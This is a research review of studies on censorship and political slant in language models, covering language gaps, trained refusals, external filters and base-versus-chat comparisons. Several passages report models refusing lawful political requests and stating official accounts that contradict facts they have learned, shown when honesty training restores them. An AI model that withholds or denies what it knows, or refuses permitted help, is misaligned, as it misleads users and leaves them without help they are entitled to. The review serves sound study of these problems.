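Ahmed and colleagues trained the classifier on the two encyclopedias that Yang and Roberts had compared, labelling 587,819 Baidu Baike articles as censored and the Chinese Wikipedia as uncensored. It correctly classified 99.98 per cent of the articles held back from training.

The classifier is too accurate to be detecting only censorship. Most encyclopedia articles cover subjects that censors have little reason to touch, such as rivers, insects and football clubs. To label nearly all of them correctly, the classifier must have learned to tell one encyclopedia from the other by style, format or vocabulary. Its labels therefore also reflect differences between the two that have nothing to do with the state.

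The researchers then tested the classifier on news articles. It labelled 93 per cent of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87 per cent of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. Its overall accuracy was 91 per cent. They take this as evidence that it detects censorship and not just cultural differences. The result shows that the classifier works outside encyclopedias, but the two groups of articles also come from different countries and follow different house styles. Sports reports from the same outlets would make a better test, because a classifier that separated those equally well would be recognising style.

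Vocabulary is a particular concern because a classifier could learn to treat Taiwanese words as signs of uncensored text. The researchers converted the Traditional answers to Simplified characters before classifying them, but this did not replace Taiwanese words with mainland ones. For example, the usual Taiwanese word for "software", 軟體, becomes 软体, whereas a mainland writer would use 软件.

Some results suggest that something like this happened. For GPT-4o mini, the classifier found the predicted difference in answers about ordinary nouns but not in those about sensitive subjects. For both Claude models, it labelled almost none of the Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of the Traditional ones. This is the reverse of the prediction, and censorship is unlikely to have caused it.

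The tests with English requests help separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's. Ahmed and colleagues asked in English and told the models to reply in one script or the other. The classifier found the predicted difference in three models instead of four, and mostly different ones, while the opinion score differed in six. They conclude that the language of the answer matters as well as that of the question. The tests also showed that a model can learn the two scripts very unevenly. Llama 3.2 failed to answer in Chinese characters 975 times when told to use Traditional ones, but only 22 times when told to use Simplified. Many of the failures were Chinese spelled out in Latin letters.

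### Chinese against English

Waight and colleagues compared Chinese with English. This comparison again requires translation, but the training text differs much more between the two. For their fourth study, in November 2023, they gave GPT-3.5 prompts in both languages, 70 about China and 191 about other countries. Among other questions, they asked whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp".

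They translated every answer into the other language, so that a reader could see each pair entirely in English or entirely in Chinese. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer that reflected better on the leader, institution or country, without knowing which prompt had produced it. On the prompts about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time. On the other prompts, they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, which Waight and colleagues found no different from guessing.

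The 52.8 per cent is an average over prompts that gave different results. For some prompts about other countries, most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt, and for others the answer to the English one. A second version of the study, which used language models as judges, partly explains this. The judges had no clear preference on Britain or the United States, but they often found the answers to Chinese prompts about Russia and North Korea more favourable as well. Across the models, the share for those two countries ranged from 53.5 to 77.8 per cent.

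On China, the same judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The researchers checked the judges against human labels, and correcting for the judges' errors barely changed the estimates.

These percentages are from 2023 and 2024, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. Waight and colleagues repeated the fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available when they published in 2026, and report that the pattern held. Their repeats are better evidence about later models than the original percentages, though the size of the gap may have changed with each release.

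The researchers also compared developers by having GPT-4o judge its own answers about China against same-language answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. GPT-4o rated DeepSeek's answer as more favourable for 99 per cent of the prompts, in both Chinese and English. The answers therefore differed more consistently between developers than between languages within one model.

In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of scripts, the Anthropic models seemed the least affected, but in the comparison with English, Claude Opus had the largest gap of the four models. The two studies tested different versions of Claude, but both results could be right. If a slant spreads between the scripts as easily as it did in the Llama 2 experiment, it would show up in a comparison with English and largely disappear in a comparison between the scripts.

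### Questions from real users

Researchers tend to ask blunter questions than ordinary users do. In their fifth study, Waight and colleagues therefore used 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 similar questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They translated the prompts into English and compared the answers in the two languages, as before. The answers from all the commercial models they tested were again more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

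The researchers estimate from a hand-labelled sample that only about 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In around half of those, the user wanted a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, and in 30 per cent the user wanted information or an opinion. Someone writing a school essay in China may well want the official tone, so a favourable reply could be what they need. The gap is more troubling when a user is trying to find something out.

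### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers. The restriction matters because text in a language spoken across many countries, such as Spanish or Arabic, comes from many media systems.

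In early 2025, Waight and colleagues put 4,941 prompts about these countries to two GPT models and two Claude models, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government and institutions than answers in English. Answers in the two languages were similar in countries with the freest press, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

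To check whether this result came from the English answers, which could be harsher about authoritarian countries, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and found a similar pattern. The pattern also mostly held when they compared against Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet. Five other measures of media freedom and censorship gave consistent results. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the relationship with press freedom generally disappeared. Speakers of Turkmen or Vietnamese therefore don't get more flattering answers about everything, although answers about China were somewhat more favourable in languages from countries with less press freedom.

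The result was weaker for questions about named leaders, where Claude's answers split almost evenly, probably because it avoids judging politicians.

The main weakness is the choice of countries, which the language rule largely dictated. Only ten are in the two lowest categories of press freedom, and all ten are wholly or partly in Asia. Of the 11 in the two highest categories, ten are in Europe and the other is South Africa. Press freedom in this sample therefore correlates with region, and probably also with wealth and with how much text a language has online. A correlation across 37 countries can't separate the effects of these factors, and Waight and colleagues rely on their Chinese studies for evidence of the mechanism.

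### Translation and ordinary opinion

Translation could create a gap in two ways. First, a question might not mean the same thing in both languages, particularly in politics. One prompt asks whether a country is a dictatorship, and its Chinese wording includes 专政, a word China's constitution uses approvingly when it calls the state a "people's democratic dictatorship". Second, translating the answers could soften or exaggerate their tone. In the 37-country study, the Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the local language instead of English, so translation had at least some effect.

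Faulty translation is unlikely to be the main cause, because a general fault should also have affected the prompts about Britain and the United States. Positive and negative sentiment also moved in the expected directions in the comparison of scripts, which involves almost no translation between languages.

Differences in what people choose to write are a harder explanation to rule out. Many people in China are proud of their country and would say so without any instruction, while much of the English text about China comes from foreigners, often critics. The same problem affects comparisons between simplified and traditional Chinese, since people in Taiwan, who write in traditional characters, have their own reasons for disliking the Communist Party. A model trained on this text would give different answers in different languages even if no government had censored anything.

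Three results suggest that national pride isn't the whole explanation. Scripted news shifted Llama 2's answers further than ordinary Chinese web text did. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were no more favourable, although people there presumably have some national pride too. Pride in China also doesn't explain the more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, whereas friendly coverage in the state media would. None of these results fully separates state control from popular opinion, because censorship and propaganda also influence what people believe and write themselves. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from direct state control and how much from opinions people would hold without it.

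Poor command of a language could also make a model's answers vaguer or more agreeable. But among the models Waight and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Claude Opus had larger gaps on China than the less capable GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet. If weak Chinese caused the favourable answers, the more capable models should have given fewer of them.

### Post-training that differs by language

Post-training can differ between languages even when the same developer makes the model. Companies may use more English examples than Chinese ones, and the people who rate answers in each language may prefer different things. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 65 per cent more often in Traditional than in Simplified characters, although the requests had the same meaning, which suggests that post-training may affect even two scripts differently. If so, it could also affect the tone of political answers. Comparing base models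 with their chat versions in each language would test this more directly.

A side study by Waight and colleagues suggests that the text in a language can produce such gaps without post-training. They asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age children should get each vaccine dose, and compared the answers with the official schedules of 59 countries. They report that having a language largely to itself was an important factor in whether a country's schedule influenced the answers. Developers are unlikely to have taught the models dozens of national vaccine schedules in post-training, so the models probably learned them from web pages. But this supports only the general mechanism, because health ministries publish vaccine schedules openly and no censorship is involved.

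The problem is greater with Chinese models, because their developers do train them on political answers. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Traditional Chinese and in English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring reflects Taiwan's position. An answer passed only if it avoided Beijing's standard phrases, did not evade the question and acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so a strictly neutral answer could fail.

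Several Western models did slightly worse in Chinese than in English. Out of ten questions, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed eight in Chinese and all ten in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed six in Chinese and eight in English. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini passed all ten in both languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Chinese, passing all ten, compared with eight in English.

Three of the six Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, while Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer question in English. Ko argues that Chinese training text alone would make the Chinese answers worse, and suspects that the developers deliberately trained their models to promote Beijing's view to foreigners, though Ko acknowledges that this is speculative.

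The evidence for it is thin. Two of the other Chinese models failed every question in both languages, and the third, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models differed by language, but the published scores differ for only 12. Of those differences, only DeepSeek Chat's is statistically significant, at p = 0.046, and that figure comes from an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. The model passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. If each of the four had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going the same way would be

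2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

which is not significant by the usual standard.

Another, less sinister explanation is that Ko asked the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan, so a Chinese model might have drawn on Taiwanese text that its developers hadn't filtered out. Ko recommends asking again in Simplified characters to test this. Official wording can also reach English text in ordinary ways. Ko points out that the international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a "Province of China", and that airlines and online shops copy that label. Nobody has measured how much this affects models.

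### Refusals when the language stays the same

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) kept the language constant and varied the country it asked about. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026, asking every question in English from an address in Australia. Two of its requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

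On average, the models refused 34 per cent of these requests for the first group and 14 per cent for the second. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising China's leader or the king of Thailand. When asked for a flyer against the Thai king, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that violated Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused. It lists training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, without determining which applies.

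The models' answers to the Board's other questions make it less likely that they absorbed a slant in favour of the restrictive governments. The Board also asked whether users should support each government and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments that allow criticism, and they cited human rights when advising against supporting the others. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but usually cited legal risk and physical danger. This looks more like caution, perhaps learned in post-training and combined with accurate information about harsh laws, than support for those governments.

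A model can therefore refuse to criticise a government without having learned a favourable view of it. The Board's results also can't show whether Thai or Chinese text contributes to the refusals, because the Board asked for the flyers only in English. Repeating the requests in each country's language would show whether refusals are more common in those languages.

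## Refusals and official answers added after pretraining

A developer can stop a chatbot from answering political questions by training the model to refuse or by adding a separate program that blocks questions and answers. Chinese companies do both, and Chinese law gives them strong reasons to do so.

### The legal duty

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI regulate a model's answers as well as its training data. As Pan and Xu describe them, Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers must screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. Violators face penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data, according to Article 21. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported that 238 services completed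 the required filing in 2024.

The regulator also tests the models' answers. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of audits that focused on high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that two other companies had improved their software for blocking sensitive content. The same legal pressure can therefore change the pretraining text, the post-training and the filters, which makes their effects hard to separate.

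In post-training, a developer might teach a model to refuse by including examples that pair a question about the Tiananmen crackdown with a polite refusal or an official account, or by asking raters to prefer such replies to frank ones. The model usually generalises to similar questions outside the examples, sometimes too broadly. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

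Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Ko cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1's refusals appeared across languages and passed to other models trained on its answers. But Casademunt and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's output gave false answers significantly less often than R1 did, possibly because the original Llama had no such censorship.

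### Filters outside the model

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters of five Chinese chat services by recording the data each service sent to the browser. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated all 240 queries five times.

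When Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen, was asked "Who is the leader of China?", it named Xi Jinping and described his position. The service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. Someone who saw only the warning could not have known that the model had answered correctly.

Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Some blocks came before the model had written anything, others after a web search or partway through the answer. In four of the services, the filters on questions blocked the same queries in all five tests. The filters on answers were much less consistent. They blocked 349 queries at least once, but only 29 of those every time, probably because a model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain something the filter catches.

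Filters can also create differences between languages that have nothing to do with training text. Qwen's filter blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty when the researchers asked in English, but the service usually answered them in Chinese. Ablove and colleagues report that the open versions of the models do not have these filters, so running a downloaded copy is one way to exclude their effects.

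Without a copy of the model, the form of a refusal still gives some indication of its source. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models in up to six languages. They attribute error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and refusals worded differently each time to fine-tuning. This is a reasonable guide, but fine-tuning can also train a model to repeat one stock sentence.

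Their results show the practice in Russian models too. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both used stock replies. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT said many websites had information on the topic and offered a search link. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out facts about them that most other models mentioned. The evidence for those omissions is weak, since the models agreed on what to mention for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures.

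### Refusals by developer

Pan and Xu's study is the main comparison between Chinese models and others. They put 145 questions to nine models in 100 separate conversations each, but managed fewer for some settings of Baidu's Ernie Bot. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

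The models also differed in accuracy, with about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" identifying him as one. It used the lack of official recognition as a reason to reject the description, whereas a model that lacked information about Wei might have invented a career for him.

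Pan and Xu also report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers, even after excluding refusals. This is weaker evidence of censorship because the overall difference depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. Their supplement shows that, without refusals, answers from ChatGLM averaged 447 characters and those from DeepSeek 386 to 425, depending on the settings. Both were at least as long as GPT-4's answers, which averaged 382 to 390.

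Pan and Xu give two reasons to doubt that the training text alone explains the refusals. If it did, they argue, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between models from Chinese and American developers. They also compared the full set of questions with 30 less sensitive ones, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, which a general difference in technical ability or caution would not explain.

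Neither argument is conclusive. The comparison between languages assumes that censored text has little influence on a model's English answers. But Chinese and American developers may train on different English text as well as different Chinese text, and Chinese standards now call for filtering in every language. What a model learns in one language can also affect its answers in another, as scripted Chinese news did in Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2. Training text could therefore have a large effect even if the gap between languages is small.

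The 30 questions have a different problem. Pan and Xu chose them partly by checking that information was available on Baidu, which censors its search results. The censored Chinese web therefore has plenty of text on these subjects, while the other 115 questions include the dissidents and protests on which it has least. If the models refused because they lacked information, they would also refuse less on the 30 questions. Pan and Xu included "I do not know" among the phrases they counted as refusals, which makes this explanation harder to rule out.

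Still, missing text probably does not explain most of the refusals. A model that lacks a fact often invents one, and post-training largely determines whether it declines to answer instead. BaiChuan refused most often on questions about democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests, which are covered extensively in English text. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That timing is consistent with regulation having an effect, but this is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain its openness.

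Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and claim only that training text cannot explain the whole gap. Their evidence makes deliberate restriction the most likely main cause. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from post-training and how much from filters, because companies can filter requests sent directly to a model as well as those typed into a website.

### The same request about another country

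A better test would keep the request the same and change only its political setting. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) comes close. It pairs 32 questions sensitive in China with Western parallels, matching the Tiananmen crackdown, for example, with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of the pairs, at least one Chinese model censored only the question about China. This criterion is easy to meet when a study tests many models, since only one has to show the difference. The models may also have had more information about Kent State, because people have written freely about it.

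Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, largely avoided this problem by asking for practical help instead of facts. They wrote 216 political requests of about 55 words, each from a citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. The requests varied in where the activity took place (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place), whether it supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people or only expressing an opinion. Versions set in different places differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

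The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

| Developer | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four US models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

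Missing knowledge cannot explain this difference. Kimi could evidently explain how to organise a petition, and the Chinese models helped with most requests set in made-up places, even though they could have learned nothing about them.

A simple bias towards the government doesn't explain the refusals well either. For activities that supported the government, the Chinese models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion and 53.7 per cent of requests to organise others. For activities that opposed it, they refused 41.7 and 65.7 per cent. A model that had only absorbed praise for the government should have readily helped to organise a rally in its favour. Liu and colleagues note that the pattern resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

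The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused about 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. But when Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time.

All this looks like trained refusal, but Liu and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their design which stage of training is responsible. They say developers might restrict too much because they are unsure what the regulator will accept, general safety training might also make models refuse political requests, or the training text might have an effect. The last explanation is plausible because the US models also refused more often when the request concerned China, although Chinese law does not govern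 most of their users. They may have learned from ordinary reporting that organising a protest in China is dangerous. The researchers also counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, so some of the 86.1 per cent may come from filters.

The results in Chinese are further evidence against a direct effect of Chinese text, which should be strongest in that language. Organising others raised refusals by 29.2 points in Chinese, about as much as in English (27.1). But the gap in refusals between China and a foreign country was only about 20 points in Chinese, compared with about 62 in English. This is partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels without saying no. Such answers made up 23 per cent of political replies in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained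 smaller than in English.

Counting refusals can therefore miss much of the control. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift from refusing to giving the state's version in Chinese models that interpret images. If a developer replaces refusals with official answers, the refusal rate falls, but users learn no more than before.

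Other comparisons have given less clear results. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that the country a prompt concerned had no effect on the pattern of refusals. Its prompts came from existing censored or controversial material, which differs in much more than place names, and this may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models specifically refuse political requests, by comparing harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but with only eight models this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence about how Chinese models treat China is much stronger than the evidence for a general difference between the two countries' models.

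### Facts that models have learned but deny

Liu and colleagues' experiment concerns willingness to help, so it cannot show whether a model has learned the facts it leaves out of its answers. Casademunt and colleagues tested this with 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to collect more than 1,500 facts that good answers should contain, and used a second model to check them. They then asked each Chinese model every question ten times.

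In the table, "stated" means a model gave the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it, and "contradicted" means the reverse. The figures are percentages of all facts.

| Model | Stated | Contradicted | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 32.2 | 28.3 |
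| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The researchers started with 960 questions and kept those on which Qwen3-32B had been least accurate, so these figures do not measure how often the models give false answers in general. The comparison also favors GPT-4.1 mini, because the facts came from its own answers.

A single answer from Qwen3-32B contained 44.9 per cent of the facts on average, while ten answers together contained 68.8 per cent. Asking only once would therefore have underestimated what the model had learned.

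Even ten answers can fail to show what a model knows. DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned almost half of the facts, but it stated between 87 and 92 per cent of them under other test conditions. Qwen3-VL-8B stated 26 per cent of the facts before further training on general examples of honesty, and 73 per cent afterwards. None of those examples concerned the censored subjects, so they could not have taught it the missing facts. The model had probably already learned nearly half of the facts but was not stating them. It may have left out the remaining 27 per cent because it didn't know them, because it had learned a false account, or because the training didn't remove all of the suppression.

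The models were also fairly good at recognising their own false answers. When Qwen3-32B was shown its answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 80.9 per cent of the untruthful ones as false and wrongly flagged 8.3 per cent of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did only slightly better on the same answers, flagging 89.8 and 6.1 per cent respectively. A model that had simply absorbed the official account should have judged it to be true.

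This is the best evidence in these studies that post-training hides knowledge in Chinese models. It does not show that censorship of Chinese text has little effect on what models learn, because these models may have learned the facts from English or other foreign text. A model trained mainly on the censored Chinese web might have learned far fewer of them.

### A feature for alignment with the Chinese government

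Researchers can also look for political tendencies inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Certain directions in this space correspond to recognisable concepts, which researchers call features. If h is the list of activations and d is the direction of a feature, they can strengthen the feature by replacing h with

h + a × d

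where a is a positive number. A negative value weakens it. Any change in the model's answers then shows what the feature does.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this method to compare Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models on the same web pages and chat conversations, then trained a program to describe the models' activations as combinations of features, with some features available to both models and others reserved for only one.

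The researchers call one of Qwen's own features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a request about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this feature made it produce something like propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Transferring the feature to Llama had almost no effect. The program found the CCP alignment feature in every training run, whereas narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared only in some.

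Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. This DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, so the two findings are not fully independent.

Every model in the comparison had already been through post-training, so the comparison doesn't show when the feature formed. Its effect on both refusals and official answers is consistent with censorship training, but it could also have formed during pretraining on official Chinese text. Both stages may have contributed, with post-training strengthening a direction that already existed. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the feature's origin. They also found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama that makes American superiority a theme of the model's answers. No American law requires that, so a national feature of this kind need not come from a government's rules on AI.

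Finding out when the feature arose would require looking for it in the base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a related comparison. On prompts sensitive in China, activations differed sharply between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, but not between those of Llama 2. This suggests that post-training changed how Qwen processes such prompts, but not that it created the feature or that anyone intended the change.

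### Telling the causes apart

These studies suggest several ways to distinguish missing knowledge, absorbed slant and trained refusal. The table gives the results expected from each one alone.

| Test | Missing knowledge | Absorbed slant | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an ordinary question | Vague or invented details, or an admission of ignorance | A fluent, one-sided account | A refusal, a change of subject or an official answer |
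| Ask it many times | The errors vary | The same account recurs | Correct facts sometimes appear |
| Have the model judge its own false answer | It does little better than guessing | It tends to accept the answer | It often recognises the answer as false |
| Move a practical request to another country | It still helps, if the task needs no local facts | It still helps, but the tone may change | It may start or stop helping |
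| Train it on unrelated examples of honesty | The facts stay missing | The account probably stays | Some of the facts return |

A filter outside the model would leave different signs, such as an error message or an answer that disappears while the user is reading it. It would not affect a downloaded copy of the model.

Censorship in real models seldom comes from only one stage of training. A Chinese developer may remove articles about a dissident from the pretraining text and also train the model to refuse questions about that person, so that the refusal hides a real gap in the model's knowledge. Some of the answers that Noels and colleagues counted as refusals were statements that the model did not know the person, which may have been true.

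An official answer learned in post-training is the hardest to distinguish from a slant absorbed in pretraining, because both are fluent and consistent. Having the model judge its own answer should help, as it did with Qwen3-32B. But a developer could train the official account so thoroughly that the model accepts it even when judging its own answer. The base model would then be the best evidence, because it has not had that training.

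## Comparing base models with their chat versions

When a developer releases both a base model and its chat version, researchers can test for a tendency before and after post-training. If the base model already has it, pretraining is the likely source. If only the chat version has it, post-training either created it or brought it out.

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Three of the models come from Western companies (Mistral in France, Meta and Google in the United States) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

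### Taking sides between countries

Their test uses 79 short accounts of a clash between two countries, covering 13 kinds of event, including border skirmishes, espionage and trade disputes. The researchers inserted every pairing of eight countries, including China. The first country named was the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others. They asked each model which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably, with the countries in both orders.

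Bladon and Bent tested 14 models in English, French and Chinese, giving 42 combinations of model and language. They kept a scenario only if the answer reversed between the two questions, as a real preference requires, in at least 70 per cent of these combinations. That left 31 scenarios. A threshold of 50 per cent would have kept 75 and a threshold of 90 per cent would have kept 18, and the main results have the same direction with either.

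The score is the average log-odds of choosing China over its opponent. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. The chat version scored +2.91. Converted to odds, these are

base: e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86 to 1

chat: e^(2.91) ≈ 18 to 1

change: e^(2.91 + 0.15) = e^(3.06) ≈ 21-fold

The chat version ended up at odds of 18 to 1. Because the base model started slightly below even odds, the shift is larger than the 18-fold figure in the paper's abstract.

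The table gives the English scores for all seven families. The approximate figures are worked out from the ranges and averages that Bladon and Bent report.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| LLaMA 3 (Meta) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
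| Gemma 4 (Google) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | about −0.7 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction one might expect from the developer's home region. The exception was Yi, which moved slightly against China. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, while Baichuan and GLM finished close to neutral. So Chinese developers don't reliably produce models that favour China in these disputes.

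Yi and GLM were also hard to measure. GLM's chat version begins every answer with a line break and Yi's often begins with an opening bracket, so neither gave much probability to the letters A and B as the first token. Bladon and Bent inserted the line break or bracket and then read the probabilities of A and B. Without that correction, Yi would have appeared to move towards China.

GLM's base model is also unusual because it already had large differences between the eight countries, which post-training narrowed. The other six base models treated the countries fairly evenly until post-training widened the differences. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu included instruction data in GLM's pretraining, but they could not check, so they exclude this model from their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

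The evidence across model families is too weak to settle whether a developer's nationality predicts the direction of the shift. Six of the seven shifts match the developer's region, but if each shift were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 12.5 per cent of the time. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but it includes GLM, whose base model is doubtful, and Mistral, whose base version gave almost no probability to either permitted answer. Without those two, four of the five remaining shifts match (p = 0.375), and the test that counts size gives p of about 0.17.

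The change in Qwen is much better established. To discourage refusals, the researchers gave chat models, but not base models, an extra sentence acknowledging valid views on both sides. The shift stayed above +3 when both versions received that sentence and when neither did. The shift also kept the same direction under three other wordings of the question. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the chat version's preference by a little under half.

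### What the preference looks like in use

Qwen's chat version favoured China more strongly against some countries than others. It scored +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, but only +0.78 against Indonesia. Some of the measured preference for China may therefore be a preference against rich Western-aligned countries.

Bladon and Bent also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, the highest and Bretherland, which sounds English, the lowest. It cannot have learned any facts about either country, so the preference does not depend on knowledge of what China has done. Qwen presumably learned to associate the sound of a name with a part of the world during pretraining, even if the preference came later.

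Qwen's preference for China was much weaker when the researchers asked each chat model to reason for a sentence or two before choosing. Its score fell from +2.91 (odds of about 18 to 1) to +0.84 (about 2.3 to 1). Its final choice was China only slightly more than half the time, because it usually picked option B, whichever country that was. Someone using Qwen would therefore see it take China's side far less often than the original odds suggest.

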